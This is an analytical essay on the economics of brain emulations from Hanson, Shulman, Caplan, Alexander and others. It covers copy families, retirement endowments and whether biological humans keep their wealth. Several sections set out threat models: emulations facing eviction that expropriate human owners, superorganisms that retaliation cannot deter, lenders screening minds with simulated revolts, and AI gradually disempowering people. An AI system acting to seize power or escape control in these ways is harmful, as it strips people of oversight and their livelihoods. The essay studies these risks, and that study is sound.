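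Hanson concluded that the dominant values would soon be those of a few capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay them. Someone might even try drugs or torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson didn't advocate this, and he suspected human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

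Selection favours emulations that spend money on comforts when doing so makes them more competitive. Suppose Carla, an emulation, spends $500 of her $6,000 annual budget on a pleasant virtual home, which lets her draft 130 contracts a year instead of 110. Without it, the lowest price she could charge per contract would rise from $46.15 to $50, so the home pays for itself. Hanson expects competition to eliminate only "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute enough to long-term productivity. He counts leisure as an investment, so emulations would keep the leisure that does contribute enough. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that they would work perhaps 12 subjective hours a day.

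Hanson expects the winners to be families whose choices bring the highest long-term financial return, whether they invest in copies, skills or rest. A family reluctant to copy itself ends up with a small share of wealth and population. One that makes copies for the pleasure of having them is more numerous at first, but it spends money on members who can't earn their keep and so has less to invest later.

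This affects their attitude to risk. Suppose a family stakes everything each month on a venture that is equally likely to raise its wealth by 80 percent or to halve it. The average gain is 15 percent a month, but one good month and one bad month leave the family with 90 percent of what it had. A family that earns a steady 5 percent a month is 10 percent richer after two months. Hanson suggested that evolved values would be roughly logarithmic over short periods, which means that halving the family's wealth would seem as bad as doubling it would seem good.

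Individual copies can take risks that few people would accept today. Suppose a family of copies spends $5,000 on each of 100 members, who go looking for new kinds of work. Ninety run out of money and lose their hardware, but the other ten bring back $100,000 each, which doubles the family's $500,000. A copy who thinks of losing her hardware as death would refuse a nine-in-ten chance of it, so over time her family would fall behind those that accept the risk.

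### Copies that last an hour

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. An emulation would make a copy at the start of the working day, and the copy would end or retire by the evening. Many tasks would take about a subjective hour. In a *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a surgeon who sleeps well one night and saves her state in the morning. To avoid paying for her to sleep again, the hospital runs a copy of her until it gets tired, lets it finish the operation, then deletes it and starts another from the saved state.

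An emulation that works 8 to 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, so replacing it with rested copies cuts the cost of its work by a factor of two or three, which is also Hanson's estimate. But a short-lived copy loses the chance to learn from the task.

Alexander takes the idea further by imagining an employer who keeps one emulation on holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of her each morning, works the copies for 24 hours and then deletes them. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays, although 99.9 percent of the firm's emulations would be working at any given moment.

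Hanson thinks that emulations would regard the end of such a copy as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. In 1994 he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. The comparison is imperfect because the copy, unlike the drinker, doesn't wake up the next day. Philosophers are divided on a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a survey that Shulman cites in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman points out that the question concerned someone's future self, not a sibling copy. Employers wouldn't have to wait for an answer, because emulations who accept such endings could offer their work at half or a third of the cost.

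### Copy families that act as one agent

A copy who agreed in the morning to end by evening might change her mind. An emulation who cares mainly about her own survival would try to escape, so her employer would have to guard her. Shulman argues that competition would favour copies who care more about their family's aims than about themselves, and so don't want to escape. He calls a group of such copies a superorganism.

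Such a family could use short-lived copies without resistance from them. It could also experiment on itself, for example by teaching a million copies in different ways, keeping the most successful, and deleting the rest to free their hardware for the next round. It could test a saved copy until it knew that copy's loyalties, then staff a whole organisation with duplicates, replacing each one before new experiences changed its values. The family could also limit its own numbers to keep wages high enough to recover the cost of this research.

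People could come to accept such sacrifice for several reasons. Some already think that they survive as long as someone psychologically similar does, so a near-identical copy is good enough. Others might put a cause above their own lives. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies take up her projects. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to train them to care about each other. If she values two of them equally, she gets more of what she wants when each values the other as much as itself.

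In a market where wages barely cover hardware, a modest advantage would let these families outbid everybody else for computers. A country could forbid them, but it might then fall behind one that didn't. In Shulman's military example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker will lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it built new hardware, so the threat of retaliation would hardly deter it.

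Hanson expects looser ties between copies. In his book, copy families share money, legal liability and political representation, and their members trust each other more than identical twins do. But most members identify day to day with their jobs and teams, and families have to work at avoiding arguments. In 1994 he noted that identical twins who grow up together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expected members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. This is a problem for Shulman's argument wherever copies live long enough to become different, though it matters less if copies that last an hour do most of the work.

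Unified families would be dangerous rivals for biological humans, but Shulman also thought they could make agreements enforceable. Two governments that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, limit what the teams may report, and regularly return them to a saved state so that they carry no secrets home.

### Losing leisure, play and perhaps consciousness

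Shulman thought that emulations would want such agreements to escape unlimited competition. Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* had described where that competition might lead. One explanation for why people joke, dance, play and make art is that these activities once showed mates and allies that a person was healthy and clever. An employer deciding which emulation to copy has better evidence, such as the record of its earlier copies. If play no longer brings any advantage, emulations who play less will gradually replace those who play more.

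Bostrom also imagined uploads handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it was cheaper. Eventually, the system might still be productive without any part of it being conscious. Shulman sums up the fear as a future in which happiness, conscious experience and humour have largely disappeared.

Selection alone could remove leisure from emulations' lives, because people already differ in how much of it they want. But if a faithful emulation is conscious, that is because of how its brain works, so choosing among faithful emulations won't remove consciousness. Somebody would have to alter or replace the brain, so this part of Bostrom's argument depends on how much of that engineers can do.

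Hanson thinks changes to emulated minds couldn't go far, because brains are too complex and too poorly understood. He expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, and perhaps some larger or smaller brain regions, but he considers it unlikely that emulations would lose any major human capacity. Alexander finds this too reassuring. Drugs can already dull sexual desire and sharpen attention, and an emulation would have no body to suffer side effects and could always be restored from a saved copy. Researchers could also run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person. Alexander worries most about employers controlling the reward centres of workers' brains, which he considers worse than slavery.

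He imagines an economy in which a company makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials to factories like its own, and no person wants the final product. Such an economy could keep growing, but he thinks it would be pointless. He sees Hanson's world as an early stage of this, in which workers have already lost some of their humanity.

### Altered minds and AI

Faithful emulations might not keep their jobs for long. Suppose one firm employs only faithful emulations, while a rival builds minds that can split into several parts, rejoin, and hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. If an altered lawyer costs $5,000 a year to run and drafts 200 contracts in that time, the price of a contract falls to $25. Carla's family then loses its work, as Ana and Beth did.

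The first firm could survive in several ways. A government might outlaw reckless alterations. Emulations might learn to improve themselves while keeping their values nearly intact, in which case staying recognisably human would put a firm at very little disadvantage. Or firms that keep to human standards might get so far ahead at the start that they own most of the resources.

The law would have to cover every place where a rival could set up. Emulations may be able to improve themselves safely, but research on altering them is risky. Shulman expects most experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and he fears that competition would force people to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk to sanity or values. A head start can be temporary, because a rival that grows 5 percent a month faster closes a hundredfold gap in about eight years.

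AI could displace faithful emulations without anyone altering a brain, and it may well arrive first. Emulation research might speed up AI development, because AI designers could use partial scans and recordings to work out how brains learn long before anyone has copied a whole one.

### Would their lives be good?

Hanson thinks most emulations would find their lives worth living. They would be poor, but they would never need to be hungry, sick, dirty or in pain, and they would spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual places. They would be copies of people who like to work, and he argues that productive people are happier. Before agreeing to be copied, emulations could watch older copies of themselves in the same job and get a fairly accurate picture of the new life. They would usually have a right to end their lives. For a utilitarian who counts lives worth living, emulations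 would add trillions to the total.

Most humans before the industrial era also lived near subsistence, and they suffered hunger and disease that emulations would escape. Anyone who thinks an emulation's life is too poor to be worth living has to say the same of most of their ancestors, or explain the difference. But someone can consistently think those ancestors had lives worth living and still prefer a future with fewer people who live better.

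In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto an emulated worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but what matters is how the emulation feels.

Her willingness to go on is good evidence of this if she is an unaltered person who knows what the job involves and is free to refuse. It isn't proof, because people sometimes stay alive out of fear, or for the sake of others, while believing that their lives contain more bad than good. Lenders select workers who are likely to repay, and a worker who endures misery without complaint may repay as reliably as one who enjoys herself.

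Caplan doubts that emulations would be free to refuse. On Econlib (2016), he predicted that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human, and that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Hanson replies in his book that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That weakens the commercial motive, but some owners might also enjoy having power over others. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into working in hidden places.

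Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that the workers are happy, and concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who love working 18 hours a day because someone selected them for it. But *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society engineered for contentment, also has low crime, full employment and plenty of food, and readers still recoil from it. People have values besides comfort and satisfaction, and Alexander thinks they may defend those values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary". In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander accepts nearly everything the book claims about what would happen if cheap emulations arrived. Much of their disagreement is about whether to welcome that future.

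Workers' reports about their own lives become much weaker evidence once engineers can alter what the workers want. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine, as an illustration rather than a forecast, an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The engineers keep returning her to her most productive states. For office work, they find that she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. They induce fear or anxiety whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until the thoughts stop, and adjust her until her values feel authentic to her. Emma might well say that she is content, but she would be judging her life by values the company trained into her. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that developers should hold off creating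 minds like Emma's until they can avoid such wrongs.

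## What biological humans would live on when they cannot earn wages

### Living like retirees

Hanson expects biological humans to live as many retired people do, earning no wages but living well on what they own. When the first emulations start work, biological humans will own everything the new economy grows from: the land under the data centres, the power stations, the patents, and the shares of the companies that make the hardware. Emulations will have to buy or rent all of it. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the emulation economy.

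Caplan's *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with Hanson, sums up their shared conclusion as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who thought people would keep getting richer even as their numbers grew. Humans would do better than robots because they would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages to live on.

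On Econlib, Caplan objected to Hanson's description of biological humans as marginalized. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of today's financial assets and housing, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company. On Hanson's premises, Caplan argued, biological humans would seem to be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Ownership would make them wealthy but may not put them in charge. In the comments, Hanson told a reader who assumed that humans would control the emulations to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

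### Two conditions

In 1994, Hanson attached two conditions to his claim that most people would get richer. The first is that they hold about the same mix of assets as everybody else, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. If companies that make and run emulations start at 1 percent of the stock market and grow a thousandfold, while other companies lose half their value because their customers have lost their wages, someone who owns the whole market becomes about ten times richer. Someone who owns only the other companies loses half her money, and so does the owner of an index fund if the emulation companies never sell shares to the public. Hanson worried that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into their homes.

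The second condition is that a large enough part of emulations' wages goes to repay loans. Suppose that $1,000 of the $5,000 each emulated lawyer earns in the illustration goes to interest on the hardware. If demand is elastic enough to employ 400 million emulated lawyers, lenders receive $400 billion a year, four times what biological lawyers used to earn. If demand is inelastic and only 4.5 million find work, lenders receive $4.5 billion, and most of the gain from cheap lawyers goes to their clients. A biological lawyer who owns no shares and rarely needs a contract gets almost nothing in either case.

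Hanson expected competition among emulations to give lenders a big share, provided the law lets lenders protect themselves against default. Lenders might refuse to lend to any copy whose family includes a deliberate defaulter, or they might lend to the copy family as a whole.

### Getting richer with a shrinking share

Biological humans can become far richer while the fraction of the world they own shrinks towards nothing. Let total wealth grow at a continuous rate g, and human wealth at a lower rate, g − d. Then

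human share after t years = starting share × e^(−dt)

If g is 100 percent a year and d is 10 percent, the human share of wealth halves in about seven years. In that time, total wealth doubles ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting level, and human wealth doubles nine times, to about 500 times. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson supposes, and human wealth again grew a tenth more slowly, the share would halve every ten months.

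A share of stock pays a biological owner as much as an emulated one, so the gap between the two groups must have another cause. Emulations may reinvest more of their income, governments may tax biological humans more heavily, or the fastest-growing firms may refuse to sell them shares. Modest, steady spending wouldn't be enough to explain the gap. Someone with $1 million growing at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, who spends $50,000 a year uses up 5 percent of her wealth in the first year, but after five years the same $50,000 is less than 0.04 percent of it. Her share of the world's wealth settles at about 95 percent of what it was. It keeps shrinking only if her spending grows with her wealth.

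Some living costs might rise because nobody can manufacture more land. If total wealth grows 1,000-fold and land prices keep pace, a group whose share of that wealth has halved can afford only half as much land, although it can afford 500 times as many factory goods if their prices stay the same. Rents would rise with the economy, and so would food prices, to the extent that growing food takes land. People who own a house and some farmland are protected as long as they can pay the taxes on them, while tenants are protected only if their investments keep up with these rising prices.

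### People with too little to invest

Hanson's answer is about biological humans as a group. He also wrote in 1994 that, without human-level AI, most wealth would consist of people's ability to work. Emulations would make that ability nearly worthless. Many people have no income except what they earn from work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century.

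How much someone needs in savings depends on how fast investments grow. If savings of W earn a continuous return r, and their owner spends c a year, then

savings after t years = (W − c/r) × e^(rt) + c/r

The savings grow indefinitely if W is above c/r and run out if W is below it. Here is that threshold for someone who lives on $10,000 a year and whose investments grow as fast as the economy.

| Growth of the economy | Savings needed |
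|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | $200,000 |
| 45 percent a year, as in Hanson's growth model | about $22,000 |
| 100 percent a year | $10,000 |
| Doubling every month | about $1,200 |

Small differences in starting wealth near the line have large effects. With growth of 100 percent a year, a person who starts with $12,000 has over $2 million after seven years, while one who starts with $5,000 runs out of money in about eight months.

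Very fast growth would therefore support almost anyone with a little money in the right investments, though even the highest returns would not help people with no savings. People are in more danger if wages collapse while returns are still ordinary, which could happen if emulations or AI systems replace workers before factories speed up.

A country whose people live by selling their labour, and who own little abroad, would lose most of its income. Its government could tax only what is within its reach, and Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities, which would probably be in other countries. Poor families often spend what money they have on schooling. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop paying for training once they think machines will soon do the work, so workers could become less competitive before anyone automates their jobs.

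In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a future in which most biological humans are idle rentiers, people who live on income from property. They scrape by on savings or state support, surrounded by medicine and technology they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the book, considers this unlikely. It argues that biological humans would do quite well if they have some capital, nobody steals or cleverly manoeuvres much of it away, and their population doesn't grow massively. Population growth is the smallest of these worries while the economy is growing quickly, because people can't have children nearly as fast as wealth would double. It would matter more if economic growth later slowed and each generation kept dividing its parents' estates.

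### Insurance, sold earnings and public funds

In *robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson proposes a way to insure against losing one's wage. The first step is to define the event precisely, for example as the labour force participation rate (the share of people working or looking for work) falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years. The second is to gather a pool of assets that should keep much of their value whether or not this happens, such as global indexes of stocks, bonds and real estate.

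One way to sell the insurance is to split each share of the pool into two claims, one that pays if the event happens by a given date and one that pays if it doesn't. If investors put the chance at 2 percent, the first claim on $100,000 of the pool would cost around $2,000. It would cost more if they expected the pool to be worth more in a world full of robots, but then it would also pay more. Hanson thinks this may be a good time to set this up, because many people worry about AI taking their jobs while most investors still consider that a remote risk.

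His example of a trigger could fail the people who most need the money. If wages fell by 90 percent, people with savings would stop working, but people without savings would have to keep looking for jobs. The participation rate might then never fall below 10 percent, and the insurance wouldn't pay out. It also wouldn't pay out if the decline took fifteen years. A trigger based on wages would work better.

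In 1994 Hanson suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a worker on $50,000 a year who sold a fifth of her pay for the next thirty years might get about $150,000. If wages then vanished, she would keep the fund shares and the buyer would bear the loss. But she has to sell early, because once buyers expect wages to last only ten more years, the same contract is worth about $77,000. A worker on $2,000 a year could raise only about $6,000 even by selling early. Hanson advised people who can't diversify to save more, but the poorest have little to save.

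Governments could buy shares on behalf of people who have none. Paying eight billion people $10,000 each would cost $80 trillion a year. A fund of $1 trillion that grew at 100 percent a year would take about four and a half years to reach $80 trillion, and could then make the payments out of its growth for as long as that growth lasted. Until then, people would need support from taxes or borrowing. A country without emulation cities would have to hold foreign shares, as Norway's oil fund does.

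Governments could also tax emulations to compensate people who lose their wages. But Hanson pointed out that, if each copy counts as a person, this takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich. The $20,000 a year that supports one biological human would support four emulations at $5,000 each. He also feared that politicians would struggle to identify who had lost out, and that people who had chosen not to diversify would later demand that somebody fix their mistake.

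### Why emulations might respect human property

Shares, insurance and public funds are claims on the emulation economy, and they are worth something only as long as emulations honour them. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson asks why workers today don't kill retirees and take their possessions. One reason is that this would threaten the legal, financial and political system that workers also rely on. Another is that many workers have direct social ties to retirees. Hanson expects emulations to be reluctant to kill and rob biological humans for the same reasons, if the two groups use the same or closely connected institutions and have many personal ties.

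In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", Robin Hanson asked what stops short people from killing all the tall people tonight. He answered that short people know another group, such as blond people, might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, and between slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it might be especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. This limits how far taxes on emulations could support people without assets, because larger transfers give emulations more reason to resent the recipients.

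The stronger argument is that emulations would rely on the same property institutions as humans. They would own assets and lend to each other, so an emulated investor who saw a government seize one group's shares would have reason to worry about her own. But she would have less reason to worry if the seizure were clearly limited to that group. "Biological" is a much clearer category than "tall", and a law could apply to biological owners alone. When Henry VIII took the land that English monasteries had held for centuries, in the 1530s, other landowners kept theirs, and many of them bought monastic land from him.

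Personal ties to emulations would probably be too weak to help biological humans much. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, waiting one minute for a biological friend to answer a question would feel like waiting almost 17 hours. If copies of only a thousand people do most of the work, very few biological humans will have a relative among them. Workers today have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire, but Hanson admits that emulations don't expect to become biological. He replies that retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways. That gives working emulations a reason to protect people who live on their savings, but only if they expect to live on savings too.

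### A small risk repeated many times

Caplan objects that emulations would have many chances to change their minds about respecting human property, because they would live through millennia in one calendar year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing that property, he puts the chance at around 40 percent per calendar year.

His figure implies about 100 generations a year. At speed 1,000, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be about 18 percent. Hanson thinks the era might last a year or two. At 40 generations a year, biological humans would have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property for two years only if the risk per generation were below about 0.13 percent.

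The calculation assumes that every generation faces the same, independent risk. If the institutions are instead equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 1 percent risk per generation, the average is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of a seizure within 100 generations is about 32 percent rather than 40. The calculation also assumes that danger grows with the time emulations experience. That seems right for opinions and conspiracies, but moving soldiers and building weapons takes physical time. Both corrections lower the risk, but it is still not small.

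Caplan doesn't expect a seizure of property, because he thinks employers would pick robot-like workers who are too docile to attempt one. This would protect biological humans if the workers were docile towards everybody, but not if they were docile only towards an employer who wanted the property for himself.

### Keeping the shares but losing control

Biological humans could also lose their influence without anyone seizing anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people fairly well today because they need people. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and firms need workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. People also steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but the paper suggests that the systems' dependence on people may matter more.

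AI that can replace workers, officials and soldiers would remove this dependence. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gains to influence politics and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

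They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich through shares or transfers, but machines make more and more of the decisions, and the economy increasingly produces things for machines. People's share shrinks as in the formula above, with political consequences. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop supplying a market that has become too small to be worth serving.

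Shares can replace the income from a job but not the bargaining power, so the political argument also applies to people who live on them. If most citizens own shares in AI companies, a government that taxes those companies' profits is still taxing its citizens, but it can collect the tax without their help. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fight, while a small shareholder can do little except sell.

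Unlike the AI systems in the paper, emulations would have human tastes, so an economy that served them would still produce films, jokes and conversation that biological humans could enjoy. But emulations don't eat, so the food supply would depend entirely on what biological humans could pay. Biological humans would be absolutely disempowered only if their share of wealth fell so far that they could no longer compete for farmland and energy. Hanson's scenario starts far from that point, with biological humans owning nearly everything, but those without assets would be unable to compete from the beginning.

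*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because chip factories need reliable power, trade and courts, and institutions that decayed badly enough to fail people might fail the factories too. The doubt is weaker for emulations, because they would have their own reasons to keep the power on and the courts open, whether or not those courts still protected biological owners.

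### Emulations facing eviction

Emulations about to lose their hardware would have the strongest motive to take human property. Shulman gave an example in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a 2008 post that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and know that Google will soon evict them.

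Shulman doubts that the Alices would accept their destruction without resisting. Nearly every other copy family expects to be in the same position before long, so the Alices could easily find allies. The ability to act through politics or violence depends more on numbers, skills and access to weapons than on legal ownership of capital. He concludes that emulations would probably expropriate the owners unless somebody could reliably make whole families accept their own destruction. But anyone with that much control over emulations could use it to build a single world authority. On this argument, biological humans could keep their property only in a world where such an authority might soon end the free competition Hanson describes.

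Hanson replied that neither step was necessary. Ordinary people in poor societies have accepted starvation, slavery and enormous inequality, he wrote, and the vast majority of those societies were not totalitarian. He also argued that lenders would anticipate the danger. They could fit hardware with devices that track and disable it, introduce better workers slowly, and avoid housing copies together if they will become obsolete at the same time. They could prefer families trained in several trades, so that no single invention makes the whole family obsolete, and test candidates in simulated revolts, hiring those who don't join. Or other copies of the same mind could own the hardware and carry out the evictions.

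Shulman answered that methods strong enough to do this would amount to powerful social control. Hanson compared them to repossessing a car and checking a job applicant's record, which nobody thinks leads to totalitarianism. Each is right about some of the methods. Spreading out the evictions is an ordinary precaution, but screening minds by putting them through fake revolts is much more powerful, and a government could use it to staff an army.

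Most of Hanson's precautions also deal with violent revolt and do little about politics. If emulations can vote or lobby, families who fear eviction can ask for their debts to be cancelled, and scattering them across many server farms won't prevent that. Letting copies own the hardware might prevent revolt, but it would leave less hardware to provide biological humans with an income.

The members of the superorganisms in Shulman's later paper would agree in advance to be deleted, so they wouldn't revolt to save their own lives. A superorganism might still fight for its place in the economy, and it would be far better organised than a crowd of frightened individuals. Biological owners would be safe from it only if it cared about their property rights, or expected to lose more than it gained by taking their property.

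Hanson mentioned another way to avoid revolts. Emulations that aren't slaves might agree to a loan only if hardware owners promised them a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow virtual world. The Alices would have much less reason to fight if eviction meant moving there. Like biological humans, they would then live on a claim that others had to honour, and would have a reason to defend such claims. But Hanson added that a society that rarely suffered revolts even without these promises should have a substantial competitive advantage.

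## The right to retire: what it would guarantee and what it would cost

A right to retire would let an emulation stop working when it chose, and somebody would have to keep running it at some stated minimum speed, whether or not it earned its running cost. Hardware owners could instead promise retirement in a loan contract, but that promise would be only as reliable as the contract, and lenders who omitted it could charge less.

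### Who holds it, and for how long

Nobody seems to have written a standard version of this right. The 2008 exchange about the Alices mentions retirement as something emulations might bargain for. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson treats it mainly as a stage of life for minds that have grown too inflexible to compete, and he expects that running them slowly from then on would be very cheap. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he adds that emulations "could be assured" of a "comfortable indefinite retirement". That describes what the emulation economy could afford, and turning it into a right would mean settling several questions.

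One question is whether the right to retire belongs to each copy or to the whole copy family. If each copy holds it, a hospital that makes a thousand copies of a surgeon each morning has a thousand retirees by night. If the family holds it, one retired surgeon might satisfy the law for all the others. The family version suits Hanson's view that ending a short-lived copy is like choosing not to remember an afternoon. Anyone who thinks the copy dies will want the individual version. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, but their examples are intellectual property and reputation, which are much easier to share than the right to go on living.

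The law would also have to specify whether it counts time by the calendar or by the retiree's experience. A retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed would take 100,000 calendar years to experience a century. A calendar limit would save little money, because at a 5 percent return, the first fifty years take up about 92 percent of the money needed to run someone forever.

The employer, the lender, the copy family or the public could pay for retirement. Public funding is risky while copying is unrestricted. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a universal safety net for digital minds would soon require limits on their reproduction. If an emulation and all its copies were each copied once a month, there would be about a billion of them after 30 months. Even at $5 a year each, they would cost the public about $5 billion a year, and ten months later about a thousand times more. The simplest remedy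 is to make whoever creates a copy pay for its retirement in advance.

Emulations could also be stored, at almost no cost and without experiencing anything. Bostrom and Shulman propose saving the states of early AI systems restricted for safety, so that people can compensate them later. Storage could likewise serve as a delay for emulations, but it would count as retirement only if somebody had a duty to restart them by a definite date.

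### The retirement endowment

Let c be the yearly running cost at human speed, s the retiree's speed, f the yearly cost of storing its state, and r the yearly return on investments. The sum that pays the bills for ever is

endowment = (cs + f) / r

A biological human living on savings faces the same threshold, but pays for food and rent instead of hardware. In the table, c is $5,000, as in the earlier illustrations, and f is zero.

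| Speed | Return of 5 percent | Return of 45 percent | Economy doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $100,000 | about $11,100 | about $600 |
| One-thousandth | $100 | about $11 | about 60 cents |
| One-millionth | 10 cents | about 1 cent | less than a tenth of a cent |

Setting f to zero is reasonable if storage is as cheap as Hanson thinks. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated the slowest speed worth using. Halving an emulation's speed roughly halves the computing power it needs, but its memories take up the same space. Slowing down therefore saves money until storage costs about as much as computing, after which further slowing saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for that point was one ten-billionth of human speed, and the fastest in his range was one-millionth. Even at one-millionth, storage would cost half a cent a year,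 which adds only ten cents to a $100 endowment.

Most of the chips in the LessWrong memo's cost estimate are there for their memory, so a retiree who occupied that memory all day would save little by thinking slowly. A thousand retirees could instead take turns on one machine, each running at human speed for a guaranteed 86 seconds a day and spending the rest of the day stored on a cheap disk. As long as loading a brain is cheap, this would cut the cost per retiree to a thousandth of the full price, but slow retirement would then consist almost entirely of storage.

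### If growth slows or energy gets dearer

A $600 endowment can sustain a retiree at human speed only while the economy keeps doubling every month. If returns fell to 5 percent a year, it would earn $30 a year, enough to run at about 1/167 of human speed. A retiree who kept running at human speed would use up the endowment in a little over six weeks.

Someone who retires long before the slowdown needs little extra money to protect herself, because it grows so fast in the meantime. The next table shows how much she needs at the start to keep running at human speed after returns drop from monthly doubling to 5 percent a year.

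| When returns drop | Endowment needed |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $100,000 |
| After 3 months | about $13,000 |
| After 6 months | about $2,150 |
| After 12 months | about $625 |

Most retirees wouldn't have that long. If the number of emulations retiring also doubles each month, about half of all retirees at any moment stopped working within the past month, and seven in eight within the past three months. Growth at that rate has to end, and a law that set the endowment by current returns would then leave nearly all of them with too little. A regulator could require the full $100,000 from everyone, but retirement at human speed would then cost about 170 times as much during the boom. Letting the guaranteed speed fall with returns would be cheaper but would guarantee very little.

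Running costs could change too. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware, so $2,500 of the $5,000 would go on energy. If energy costs rise at a steady rate e each year, the endowment needs $2,500 / (r − e) to cover them. With returns of 5 percent and energy costs rising 3 percent a year, the total endowment for running at human speed is $175,000. If energy costs rise as fast as investments grow, no finite sum is enough. If hardware prices instead fell 5 percent a year and energy costs stayed the same, the endowment would drop to $75,000.

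Energy could well become expensive in a crowded economy, because power stations and cooling need land and water. A retirement fund could protect its members by owning power stations and computers, since it would then collect the higher prices as well as pay them. Otherwise the law has to decide who bears the risk of rising prices. Retirees guaranteed a fixed sum would have to run more slowly as prices rose, whereas if they were guaranteed a speed, whoever promised it would have to pay the extra cost.

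### Is slow retirement a good bargain?

With $100, a retiree could immediately buy about 175 hours of experience at human speed. If she instead invested it at 5 percent, the interest would let her run at one-thousandth speed forever, giving her less than nine hours of experience a year. She would need twenty calendar years to accumulate 175 hours that way.

Suppose that each year there is some risk h that a war, a bankruptcy or a change of government ends her retirement. Her expected experience from slow retirement, divided by what she could buy immediately, is

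r / h

So slow retirement gives her more life only if the return is higher than the yearly risk of losing everything. With a return of 5 percent and a risk of 10 percent, she can expect about 88 hours instead of 175. In an economy that doubles every month, the return is over 800 percent a year, so slow retirement is the better choice even if the institutions are very unstable.

A slow retiree may still not experience much life. Hanson warns that upheavals in the emulation economy would limit her life, as they would the lives of biological humans, who are also slow. If the era lasts two calendar years, a retiree at one-thousandth of human speed experiences about 17 hours of it. Grace writes that at the slowest speeds, "immortality looks a lot like dying". A mind running at one ten-billionth of human speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

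Storing emulations first and retiring them later at a faster speed could be cheaper still. With monthly doubling, $24 grows to about $100,000 in one year, and 0.6 cents grows to the same amount in two. An employer could set aside a few cents for each emulation, store them all, and promise to run them at human speed forever once the boom ends. The emulations would lose no experience by waiting, but they would depend completely on whoever held the files and the money.

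### What a ten-hour copy would cost

The endowment is a small expense for an emulation with a long career, but it can be most of the total cost of a short-lived copy. The table uses a running cost of $5,000 a year and a $100 endowment, which at a 5 percent return would pay for running at one-thousandth speed.

| Time worked | Running cost | With endowment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.57 | $100.57 | 176-fold |
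| 10 hours | $5.70 | $105.70 | about 18-fold |
| 1 week | $96 | $196 | about double |
| 1 year | $5,000 | $5,100 | 2 percent |

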